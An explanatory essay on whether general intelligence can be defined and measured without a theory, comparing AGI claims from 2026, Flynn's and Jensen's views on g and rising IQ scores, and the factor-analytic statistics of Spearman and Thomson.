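# Whether general intelligence can be defined without a theory when AI systems are tested for it

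## The question, and three meanings of general intelligence

In ordinary speech, general intelligence is whatever lets a person move between different kinds of problems and cope with most of them. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since the early twentieth century. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now want to measure it in machines, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let people compare AI systems. A machine with general intelligence at roughly the human level is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers disagree about whether any benchmark measures it. Part of their disagreement is over two questions that have little to do with machines: whether anyone can measure general intelligence without first defining it, and whether anyone can define it without relying on a theory of what minds do or how they work.

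In September 2026 people looked at much the same systems and disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. In March Huang had taken AGI to mean the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, he left that definition out of his September post. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that the models are astounding but that AGI has "absolutely" not arrived. His standard was the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Blaise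 Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed that month for Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, dates AGI to the first large language models, the systems that learn to predict the next word of a text.

An earlier dispute shows more clearly that people can hold similar views of current AI systems while disagreeing about whether general intelligence exists. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people seem general to themselves only because the problems they can apprehend are the ones they can think of (Fast Company, 2025). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers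 the exchange. Fortune (2026) reports that in Davos a month later, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun also denied that language models lead to human-level intelligence.

### Where the term AGI came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on AI and nanotechnology. His definition, reproduced in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), covers systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could stand in for human intelligence in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations". Few people noticed, and a few years later a group of AI researchers came up with the same term while looking for a book title. Accounts of this second coinage differ. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026)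 credits Shane Legg alone, who is one of its authors, and gives the date as 2001. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) credits Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss together and gives the date as 2002.

Goertzel, who edited the book, recalls in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that the phrase appealed partly because it echoed "general intelligence" in psychology, the thing supposed to underlie IQ tests. But psychologists used those words in a technical sense that AI researchers mostly did not adopt. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) notes with some surprise that the AI debate has largely ignored the literature on testing people, although that literature does contain a definition.

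### Level, pattern and capacity

People now use "general intelligence" in at least three ways.

General intelligence can mean a level of breadth and skill comparable to a human's. Halperin's well-educated adult is one such standard. Breadth and skill can vary separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser observes, and the first large language models had breadth even though they were barely articulate. Anyone setting the level has to decide how much of each to require.

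General intelligence can also mean a pattern in a population's test scores. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together; it is near +1 when people who do well on one test also do well on the other. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, a finding now known as the positive manifold. To explain this, he proposed a single latent variable, an unobserved quantity assumed to underlie the scores. Statisticians call the general factor they extract from such correlations *g*. According to Krakauer's summary, one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in human scores. In this tradition, general intelligence consists of correlations between abilities, regardless of how many abilities there are.

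General intelligence can also mean a capacity, which is whatever inside a system produces the breadth. Such a capacity is a construct, an attribute that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from behaviour, as they do with reasoning ability. Krakauer distinguishes it from the pattern by calling the statistic psychometric *g* and its supposed cause psychological *g*. A researcher can accept the statistic and still doubt that psychological *g* exists.

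An invented example shows how the pattern and the level can vary independently. Four systems take three tests on which the average adult scores 80 out of 100.

| System | Arithmetic | Reading | Maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Every pair of tests correlates above 0.97. A statistician would extract a much stronger general factor from this table than from human data, even though all four systems perform very poorly.

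Another system, E, scores 91, 88 and 93, which beats the average adult on every test. E can therefore reach the level, but it can't show the pattern of correlations between tests, because that pattern is a property of a population and is calculated from differences between test-takers.

The correlation also depends heavily on which population is tested. Suppose three strong systems score 95 and 85, 90 and 90, and 85 and 95 on arithmetic and reading. Each beats the average adult on both tests, but the correlation between the two scores is −1. If they are pooled with A, B, C and D, the correlation rises to 0.99, though no system has changed. Krakauer warns of this effect in real data, since early language models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. When he looked within shorter periods, the share of variation that one factor could account for on four benchmarks fell from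 92 percent, among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, to 64 percent, among models from September 2024 onwards. His two groups held only eight and four models, so the drop is a hint at most, but it illustrates how the correlation between tests could weaken even as models improve, as these did.

The capacity is harder to measure with scores. System E might be a single mechanism that learned all three skills, or it might pass sums to a calculator, texts to a reading program and maps to a route planner. The scores would be identical. A system could also be a superb learner that has so far learned almost nothing, and it would fail every test in the table. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, makes a similar point when he tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn and reason much better. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival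 have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also deny that success on tasks is sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, express the difference between breadth and capacity mathematically. Here f(t) is a system's score on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q is a probability distribution over tasks. They define generality as the expected value of f(t) when t is drawn from Q. Realism, their term for the second view, adds a hidden list of k numbers, I, that represents the system's intelligence, and for each task a function h that converts the list into a score, so that f(t) = h(I). They recommend keeping generality and dropping realism.

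Both formulas can yield the same number for the same system. Realism adds a claim about where the number comes from, and the strength of that claim depends on k. If k may be as large as the number of tasks, I could simply be the list of scores, which makes the claim trivial. The claim becomes interesting when a few hidden numbers reproduce performance on many tasks.

The December quarrel looks less like a contradiction once these meanings are separated. LeCun's evidence concerned what people can actually do. For example, they are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search through enough moves. Hassabis was talking about a capacity to learn. According to The Decoder, he granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Humans may well have such a brain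 and still be poor at most possible tasks.

### How far seventy definitions agree

Some of this confusion might go away if experts shared a definition. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy, with 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They found three recurring features: intelligence is a property of an individual agent dealing with its environment, it has to do with succeeding at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into their own definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

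That is a fair amount of agreement, but some entries on their list do not fit it. For the psychologist Arthur Jensen, intelligence is a general factor running through all types of performance, which is the pattern. Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" is a very pure statement of the capacity, and Hassan Masum's "doing well at a broad range of tasks" is close to the level. Edwin Boring famously defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. This is an operational definition, one that identifies a concept with the procedure for measuring it, and it does not mention goals or environments. Legg and Hutter's summary describes individual agents, so it leaves out the pattern. It is also not quite an independent finding, because they had already built a formal theory of intelligence around the same idea. They do not present it as the one correct definition, and they doubt that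 any definition could objectively be the correct one.

Later writers still group these meanings together. For example, *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) lists the *g* factor, achieving goals across environments and acquiring skills efficiently as different definitions of one concept.

Accepting Legg and Hutter's sentence doesn't settle any particular case either, since two people can accept it and still disagree about which goals and environments count. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim met definitions based on task performance, but not those based on a map of capabilities, a psychometric profile or the efficiency of learning. Under economic definitions,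 it could not be decided without evidence that the systems replace human labour. Aguilera Briones acknowledges choosing and scoring the definitions alone. Another scorer might score some of them differently, but many scores would have to change for the verdicts to agree.

### What "theory-free" could mean

People who ask for a definition of general intelligence that favors no particular theory may want quite different things.

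The least demanding way to define general intelligence without a theory is to leave out only a theory of the mechanism. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, do this by naming ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposing to test what a system accomplishes in each while staying agnostic about how it does so. Their definition still relies on theories of human cognition, because the ten faculties come from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Burnell and colleagues expect that some aspects of human cognition may turn out not to matter for machines, and that machines may have processes that people lack.

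A stricter requirement is that the definition assume no theory of which tasks count and how much. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" does not meet this requirement, because people differ too much among themselves and there is no canonical distribution of tasks or agreed way to combine abilities. The choice of weights alone can change which system ranks higher. If one system scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in social understanding, and another scores 60 and 75, the first has the higher average with equal weights, 70 to 67.5. If social understanding counts double, the second has the higher average, 70 to about 63. Dhar and colleagues' measure depends on this judgement through the distribution Q in its formula. They ask only for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, which leaves open what the sample should represent. Burnell and colleagues report a profile across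 the ten faculties, so they need no single total, but they still have to choose whom to compare the machine with, and they choose adults with at least an upper secondary education.

The most ambitious goal is a definition with no substantive assumptions. Legg and Hutter's formal theory is the best-known attempt to provide one mathematically. Their measure is exact, but it depends on the choice of a reference machine, an abstract computer that determines how simple or complex each environment counts as being. That choice can decide the result. According to _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (2025), the right reference machine can make any software agent score as optimal.

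Goertzel doubts that the lack of an agreed definition does much practical harm. He points out that biologists study viruses without a crisp definition of life. This seems right about studying things, and the psychologist James Flynn also left room for broad concepts that mark out a field before it has a theory. But people who test AI systems for general intelligence also score them on it, whereas biologists don't score viruses on how alive they are.

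## Concepts before theory and concepts inside a theory

Flynn made his case for broad concepts in a two-page paper, *Intelligence: Pre-Theory and Post-Theory* (2014), which argues that a concept such as intelligence can exist on two levels. A pre-theory concept, which he also calls a heuristic, is a broad description that tells researchers what to study before they have a theory of it. A theory-embedded concept gets a precise meaning from a particular theory, which also makes it measurable. Flynn's pre-theory concept of intelligence is "solving problems of cognitive complexity". He compares it to the working concepts of other fields, such as the allocation of scarce goods and services in economics and political authority in political science.

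Flynn's main illustration comes from astronomy. People once asked what propels heavenly bodies through space and made no progress. They did better when they asked how the presence of one body affects the movements of others, a question broad enough to allow three incompatible answers. Descartes thought that the sun's rotation stirred the ether into a whirlpool that carried the planets round. Newton thought that bodies attract each other in proportion to their masses and in inverse proportion to the square of the distance between them. Einstein thought that mass curves the space around it and that the curvature determines the orbits. Flynn says that Newton's theory was so successful that his followers took its key concept for a description of the whole field and defined astronomy as the study of attraction across space. Einstein's theory would fall outside that definition.

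Flynn accuses Arthur Jensen of doing the same with *g*. By Flynn's account, Jensen's *The g Factor* (1998) replaced the ambiguous concept of intelligence with *g* and then judged every other finding by whether it was compatible with *g*. Jensen concluded that the large IQ gains of the twentieth century were hollow because they did not correlate with *g*. Flynn concludes that "pre-theory precision equals post-theory poverty".

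Flynn had moved partway towards this position in his 2007 book *What Is Intelligence?* In its third chapter, *Towards a new theory of intelligence*, he praises the beauty of Jensen's theory and says that virtually all his own work in psychology responded to problems Jensen had posed, but he still thinks that psychologists must "transcend a g-ocentric approach". *Shattering Intelligence*, an essay he adapted from the book, proposes separate organising concepts for studying intelligence in the brain, in differences between individuals and in trends across whole societies. He accepts *g* for differences between individuals. For social trends he suggests something like social utility, since societies develop the skills they have a use for.

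The 2014 argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before a theory exists, researchers need some concept to pick out the phenomena they will study.
2. A concept becomes precise only when a theory makes it so.
3. Researchers who mark out a field with one theory's precise concept will dismiss the phenomena and theories that do not fit it.
4. So nobody should demand a precise definition of intelligence before research begins.

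### How much theory is in "cognitive complexity"

Flynn's heuristic may already depend on a theory. In *Shattering Intelligence* he praises the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC), a standard IQ test, because its ten subtests are cognitively complex enough for a child with a high IQ to beat the average child comfortably on all of them. He says this is equivalent to calling the WISC a good measure of *g*. Tying shoelaces would make a bad subtest because nearly everyone can do it. Linda Gottfredson, a *g* researcher who replied to the essay, also calls complexity the active ingredient in intelligence tests. If "complex" just means "closely correlated with *g*", Flynn's pre-theory concept is the same as Jensen's.

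He could avoid this by relying on ordinary judgement of how complex a problem is, as he seems to do in the 2014 paper. Ordinary judgement works reasonably well for people but less well for machines, because how hard a problem is depends on who or what has to solve it. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person but trivial for a calculator.

Flynn also admits that researchers occasionally have to revise a heuristic, and his astronomical example shows why. Anyone who asks what propels the planets assumes that a moving body needs something to keep it moving, which is false according to Newton's first law of motion. The revised question depends on less theory, but it still depends on the assumption that bodies affect one another. Flynn gives no rule for how much theory is too much. The most defensible reading of his distinction is probably that a concept is pre-theory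 in a given dispute if all sides can accept it as a description of what they are trying to explain, so its status can change from one dispute to another. Descartes, Newton and Einstein, for example, could all have accepted the revised question.

An operational definition, such as the score on a particular test, is precise without a theory, so the premise that precision comes only from theory is too strong. A theory adds a reason to think that the precise concept is worth having.

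The history of astronomy also contains evidence against the premise that precise concepts lead researchers to dismiss rivals. Newton's theory predicted the planets' positions so exactly that nineteenth-century astronomers could detect a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds a century (roughly a hundredth of a degree). Einstein explained it in 1915. With a vaguer idea of gravitation, nobody would have known there was anything to explain. Flynn can reply that he objects only to using a precise concept as the boundary of a field. Whether scientists tend to misuse precise concepts in this way is a historical question, and his main evidence in psychology is the dispute over IQ gains.

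### Rising IQ scores

Flynn gives these figures for American children in *Shattering Intelligence*. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a separate test in which the child must work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes.

| Test | Gain in IQ points, 1947 to 2002 |
| --- | --- |
| WISC Information (general knowledge) | 2 |
| WISC Arithmetic | 4 |
| WISC Similarities (what two things have in common) | 24 |
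| Raven's Progressive Matrices | about 27.5 |
| Full WISC | almost 18 |

Psychologists scale IQ so that the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average child of 2002 would have beaten about 95 percent of the children of 1947 on Similarities, but only about 55 percent on Information. Stephen Ceci, a developmental psychologist who also replied to Flynn, puts the general rise in IQ at about 0.3 points a year and says researchers have found it in nearly 30 countries. People were slow to notice the rise because test publishers periodically reset the average to 100.

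Flynn describes Information and Similarities as good measures of *g*, yet scores on Information hardly rose while scores on Similarities rose sharply. Jensen's 1990s chapter *Phlogiston, Animal Magnetism, and Intelligence* helps explain why this mattered so much to *g* researchers. A test's *g* loading is its correlation with the general factor. To find out whether an outside variable is related to *g*, Jensen checks whether the tests with the highest loadings are also the most closely related to that variable. He reports rank correlations from about 0.50 to 0.95 for the heritability of test scores, some reaction times and several other variables, but gains over time do not show this pattern.

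Algebra gives the same result. Suppose a person's score on test *i* is *aᵢ* + *λᵢg* plus some unrelated influences, where *λᵢ* is the weight of *g* in the test and *aᵢ* is the expected score when *g* is zero. If *g* rose between two generations and nothing else changed, the average gain on each test would be *λᵢ* times the rise in *g*. Scores on Similarities rose by twelve times as many points as scores on Information, so *g* would need twelve times the weight in Similarities, which can't be right if both tests are good measures of *g*. A rise in *g* alone therefore cannot have produced these gains, and Flynn does not claim that it did.

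Flynn disputes the step from "these are not gains in *g*" to "these are not gains in intelligence". If departing from *g* makes a trend insignificant, no trend can ever show the limits of *g*. Flynn points out that people who are good at the piano are usually good at the organ too. If a country's pianists improved and its organists did not, musicians would still be interested in the change.

Gottfredson accepts that the averages did not rise in step with the loadings and finds this intriguing, but she thinks Flynn confuses averages with correlations. If everyone gained ten pounds, taller people would still tend to be heavier. Likewise, children can improve on Similarities but not on Arithmetic without changing how closely the two scores correlate, and she says the correlation remains very high. This is a good objection to Flynn's claim to have shattered general intelligence. It is a weaker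 objection to his view that skills which correlate among individuals can develop separately over time, because he says in the same essay that *g* holds among individuals.

Her other main objection is that nobody knows whether the extra IQ points represent *g* or something else, because an IQ score ranks a person against others of the same age, and the number of correct answers behind it means nothing by itself. She would like to have historical records of reaction times, which have a true zero and equal units, and suspects that they might have explained the gains long ago. Jensen's chapter gives some reason to look at reaction times. He reports that combined reaction times on several very simple tasks correlate at about −0.70 with *g*, meaning that quicker people tend to score higher. Here a precise concept suggested an observation that "solving problems of cognitive complexity" probably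 would not have suggested. Gottfredson also says that the gains show how much researchers have yet to learn about intelligence or its measures, so she does not seem to be trying to shut the subject down.

Her doubt about the points concerns measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in two groups. If Similarities meets this condition, children of 1947 and 2002 with equal reasoning ability should get the same score on average. Flynn's own explanation of the gains gives a reason to suspect they would not. He thinks children have learned to put on "scientific spectacles", so more of them say that a dog and a rabbit are both mammals, and fewer say that you use a dog to hunt a rabbit. Some children in 1947 may have been able to classify animals but not realized that the question called for it.

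Statisticians test for this by fitting one model to both generations and checking whether *a* and *λ* for each subtest can stay the same without making the fit much worse. Gottfredson remarks that different demographic groups yield the same *g* even when their averages differ a lot, but this is mainly evidence about the loadings. The *a* for Similarities could still have risen between 1947 and 2002, so that children of equal ability would score differently in the two years. Part of the 24-point gain would then come from a change in how children understood the question, and neither Flynn nor his critics could treat all 24 points as a gain in the ability.

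Eric Turkheimer, a behavioral geneticist at the University of Virginia, criticises Flynn for conceding too much to *g*. He argues that psychologists could define abstract thinking and practical knowledge as separate abilities among people of a single generation, and that these abilities would closely match the gains between generations. He doesn't think either this division or *g* is the correct one.

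The participants mostly agree about the scores, so some of their disagreement is about what a word means. To show that the gains are not hollow, Flynn needs evidence that they made a difference outside the test. In the 2014 paper he says that cognitive skills uncorrelated with *g* predict university performance, and that the diversification of skills over time predicts economic growth. If these findings hold up, they are the best support for his side, but he cites no studies for them, and the paper's only reference is to Jensen's book.

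The same figures show that a vague concept gives little help in choosing test items. All four individual tests in the table involve solving problems of some complexity. A test-maker who picked Information and Arithmetic would find an average gain of 3 points, and one who picked Similarities and Raven's would find nearly 26. Flynn's heuristic rules out shoelaces, but it gives no basis for choosing between these two pairs or for weighting the tests. He never offered it for that purpose, since he holds that anyone who wants to quantify intelligence needs a theory first. His argument therefore supports people who study intelligence in AI systems without having defined it, but not those who put a number on it.

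### Jensen's proposal to drop the word

Jensen also thought that defining intelligence was a waste of time, but he went further and recommended that psychologists immediately stop using the word in any scientific context. In his chapter on phlogiston, he compared intelligence to that substance, which eighteenth-century chemists believed escaped from burning materials as flame. Some materials gain weight when they burn, so phlogiston's defenders had to claim that it had negative weight. Chemists abandoned the idea when they understood combustion as rapid oxidation. Jensen expected psychologists to abandon intelligence too, since they had failed to agree on its meaning after nearly a century of trying. He would not replace the word with a synonym, with "intelligences" in the plural, or with qualified versions such as practical or social intelligence. He also rejected Boring's definition, which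 he called "patently vacuous".

He starts with abilities instead. An ability is anything a person can do voluntarily and repeat at a better-than-chance rate, provided that observers can assess it against an objective standard. Jumping a two-foot hurdle is an ability, and so is answering "35" to 5 × 7. An ability is mental if differences in eyesight, hearing, strength or dexterity account for an insignificant part of how people differ in it, so multiplication is a mental ability but jumping a hurdle is not. Items that correlate with one another make up a test. Factor analysis, a statistical method for reducing many correlations to a few underlying factors, then sorts the tests into a hierarchy with *g* at the top.

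This is only an apparent counterexample to Flynn's premise that research needs a broad concept to get started, because Jensen's "mental ability", like Flynn's "solving problems of cognitive complexity", picks out the phenomena before anyone has a theory of them. Jensen's concept is also more exact, and it doesn't refer to *g*. A child's skill at saying what dogs and rabbits have in common meets all of Jensen's conditions, so by his definitions a 24-point rise is a rise in scores on a test of mental ability, whatever happened to *g*. In the same chapter he says that researchers must eventually study in its own right every factor they can reliably replicate. So Flynn's charge that Jensen let *g* decide what counts as a phenomenon doesn't fit this chapter very well, although Flynn made it against the later book.

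The comparison with phlogiston can also be used to defend the concept of intelligence. Chemists gave up phlogiston but, as Jensen himself says, they kept combustion, which phlogiston had been used to explain. Whether to give up intelligence too depends on which of the two it resembles. People who say that someone solves problems *because* she is intelligent are using the word as an explanation, and Jensen's complaint applies to them. In Flynn's heuristic the word refers to the problem-solving, which nobody proposes to abandon.

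Jensen designed his definitions for people, and they would be awkward to apply to AI systems. He requires the behaviour to be conscious or voluntary, so a tester would have to decide whether a language model does anything voluntarily, which itself takes a theory. His condition for "mental" depends on how eyesight and dexterity vary in a population, so the tester would also have to find counterparts to eyesight and dexterity among machines.

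### The LessWrong entry on general intelligence

LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about AI, has a wiki entry titled *General intelligence* that applies a distinction like Flynn's to AI. According to the entry, the pretheoretical phenomenon is that people achieve a far greater variety of things than other animals do, across many domains for which people have no instincts. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, whereas people learned to build skyscrapers. Any definition that includes a hypothesis about how people manage this is theory-laden.

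The entry has no byline, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, very probably wrote it. A companion entry credited to him, *Artificial General Intelligence*, has several almost identical sentences. That entry was last updated in February 2017, and this one probably dates from about the same time. The LessWrong team explains in *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* that Yudkowsky and others wrote many such pages between about 2015 and 2017 for Arbital, an online encyclopedia project, and that LessWrong later imported them. Someone edited the entry as recently as February 2025.

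The entry also argues against using *g* in AI research, but for a different reason from Flynn's. AI researchers want to know what separates humans from chimpanzees, and *g* describes only differences among humans. Similarly, someone trying to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay up at all, and a "Fly-Q" calculated from differences between individual pigeons would be of little help. If every human brain shared a mechanism for learning new domains equally, that mechanism might explain most of the gap between people and chimpanzees without contributing to *g* at all.

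A psychology researcher commenting on the EA Forum objects to this use of the phrase. The researcher argues that "general intelligence" is a psychometric concept, and that people who take it for a distinctive mental faculty have seriously misunderstood the last 120 years of research. Flynn warned against claims like the first, which reserve the phrase for one theory. The claim that no such faculty exists is more serious, because there is evidence for it.

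Some of that evidence comes from an experiment whose abstract MindBlog (2007) reproduces. Researchers gave a large battery of cognitive tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children and the chimpanzees were very similar in their skills for dealing with the physical world. The researchers took this to contradict the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence, and to support the idea that humans instead have a special set of social skills for learning from others and exchanging knowledge in groups. The children were too young to read or go to school, so the experiment cannot rule out a general advantage that appears later. Piantadosi and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of simple tasks. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Piantadosi says that people did better on virtually all of these tasks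 and instead proposes "an overall general capacity difference".

Both camps can accept that humans have achieved far more, in far more domains, than chimpanzees have. So the entry's description of the phenomenon is pre-theory relative to their dispute, in the same sense as for Flynn's astronomers. The name "general intelligence" is not pre-theory, because the author gives it to a widely applicable capacity that supposedly produces the achievements, and the social explanation denies roughly that. The author partly acknowledges this by introducing the capacity only for the sake of argument. Skyscrapers are also weak evidence about what any single brain can do, because they are the work of societies that accumulated knowledge over many generations.

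The author then offers a slightly more specific account, that general intelligence is the ability to learn to model many domains and to plan within and across them, and calls it theory-laden. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can plan a winning sequence of moves but can't work out that a phone call in the night would leave its opponent tired. An older wiki entry, edited on the Alignment Forum from 2012 to 2022, used nearly the same definition as Legg and Hutter. That definition is close to the newer entry's account, so by the same standard it probably contains some theory too.

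None of this provides a way to measure general intelligence. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares admit that they cannot quantify challenges and environments well enough to give a formal definition, and say that they find this unsatisfying. But the phenomenon they start from still affects what a tester should look for. According to the LessWrong entry, a mind could be much more general than a chimpanzee's and still weaker than a human's, perhaps because it lacks the special abilities that people evolved for throwing stones and outwitting each other. Such a system would fail a benchmark whose pass mark is the average adult's score.

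## The general factor g: a statistic and the theories behind it

Flynn treated *g* as a concept that gets its meaning from a theory, but Spearman, who invented it, started without one. In 1904 he observed that psychologists usually picked a faculty, such as attention or imagination, and then looked for whatever went with it. He planned instead to collect scores and calculate how closely they correlated, leaving the nature of the mental processes for later. He also did not define intelligence in advance. He accepted four kinds of evidence for it: a pupil's place in school examinations, the same place adjusted for age, teachers' impressions of who was bright, and common sense outside school. To measure common sense in one village, he asked the oldest child in his sample to rank the others.

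Spearman's best-known correlations come from at most 33 pupils at a boys' preparatory school. "Pitch" here means the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classics | | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
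| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |

Every correlation is positive, which is the positive manifold. The columns are also roughly proportional to one another, a pattern Spearman called a hierarchy. For example, the correlation of English, maths, pitch or music with Classics is between 1.02 and 1.16 times its correlation with French. He took this to mean that all six activities draw on one common source, Classics most heavily and music least.

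He also corrected his correlations for measurement error, which pulls them towards zero. In the village school, the rankings for intelligence correlated at 0.38 on average with tests of pitch, light and weight. The rankings correlated with one another at 0.55, and the sensory tests with one another at 0.25. Dividing 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25) gives about 1.02, and he concluded that whatever the rankings had in common was the same thing that the sensory tests had in common. This result rests on data from 24 children and a very large correction. No true correlation can exceed 1, and he warned that the formula can produce values above 1 when supposed measurements of one thing actually measure several.

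He was more cautious about what the common source was. He called it general intelligence only provisionally, and described it as "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets leave open whether it is one function or several, which is most of what psychologists have argued about since.

### From correlations to a factor

The one-factor model turns this idea into an equation. Rescale every test so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. A person's score on test *i* is then

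score*ᵢ* = *λᵢg* + *sᵢ*

where *g* is the person's position on the general factor, *λᵢ* is the test's loading, and *sᵢ* is a specific part that has nothing to do with *g* or with any other test. If *g* also has variance 1, the correlation between tests *i* and *j* is *λᵢλⱼ*. This is why the columns should be proportional: each column is the same list of loadings multiplied by a different number.

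If three tests all correlate at 0.5 with one another, then *λ*² = 0.5, so each loading is about 0.71. *g* accounts for 50 percent of the variance in each test, and the rest is specific to that test.

The first principal component is a different quantity, although people often call it *g* as well. It is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between people, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. In this example the weights are equal, so each is 1/√3. The plain sum of the three scores has a variance of 6, which is three variances of 1 plus six covariances of 0.5 (each pair counts twice). Dividing the sum by √3 reduces its variance to 2, which is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The total variance of the three tests is 3, so the first component accounts for 67 percent of it.

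The first component accounts for more than the factor's 50 percent because it is a sum of the test scores, including the parts specific to each test. The factor is a latent variable that only has to account for the correlations. If the three tests were unrelated, the first component would still account for 33 percent, but the one-factor model would show nothing in common. The gap shrinks as tests are added, so with ten tests that all correlate at 0.5, the component's share falls to 55 percent while the factor's stays at 50. Krakauer's figure of 40 to 60 percent for human scores refers to the first component, so it probably slightly overstates how much the tests have in common.

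Three tests can't show that the model is right, because they give three correlations from which to calculate three loadings, and some solution nearly always exists. Four tests give six correlations with only four loadings to calculate, so the model can fail. For example, it requires that r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄, where r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on. Spearman later used differences between such products, called tetrads, to check for a general factor.

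People who skip this check can mistake two abilities for one. In *The Fundamental Intuition*, published by Cato Unbound, Turkheimer imagines two unrelated abilities, *h* and *i*, and tests that need some of each. All the tests will correlate positively, because lacking an ability never raises a score. Suppose that tests 1 and 2 load 0.8 on *h* and 0.3 on *i*, while tests 3 and 4 have the reverse. Tests 1 and 2 then correlate at 0.73, as do tests 3 and 4, and every other pair correlates at 0.48. The first component takes 67 percent of the variance, just as in the example with one factor. The second eigenvalue is 0.77, so an analyst who followed the common rule of discarding components with eigenvalues below 1 would report a single dimension. But the products are 0.53 and 0.23, so the one-factor model fails badly.

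### The same correlations without a general cause

Tetrads can rule out some arrangements of two abilities, but not the theory of Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman's. According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general factor. He supposed that the mind contains many small independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. The bonds could be genes, habits or pieces of information.

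Suppose 1,000 independent elements vary from person to person, each with a variance of 1. Each test draws on a random half of them, and a person's score is the sum of those 500. Two tests will share about 250 elements. Only the shared elements contribute to the covariance between the two scores, so it is about 250. Each test has a variance of 500, so the correlation is about 250/500 = 0.5. In general, if two tests draw on fractions *p₁* and *p₂* of the elements, the expected correlation is √(*p₁p₂*), which here gives √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) derives this formula from Thomson's assumptions.

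Three such tests would produce exactly the same correlations as the earlier example. A statistician would extract a factor with loadings of 0.71, although no single cause produced the scores. *Measuring mental capacity*, which compares the two models, calls them "statistically indistinguishable" but radically different as accounts of how the brain works.

Tredoux thinks Thomson only described *g* in pieces, because if every bond can contribute to every test, each bond is already a small general ability. Chance alone does not produce the correlations, since arithmetic and reading tests that drew on separate pools of bonds would not correlate. The algebra partly supports him. The total of a person's 1,000 elements correlates at 0.71 with every test, and among people with the same total, the tests are expected to be uncorrelated. So the total has all the mathematical properties of *g* in the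 one-factor model.

Two people can have the same total while being strong in different elements. Improving one element would raise scores only on the tests that use it, whereas raising *g*, understood as a single quantity behind all the tests, would raise every score. Correlations measured at one time cannot show which of these would happen.

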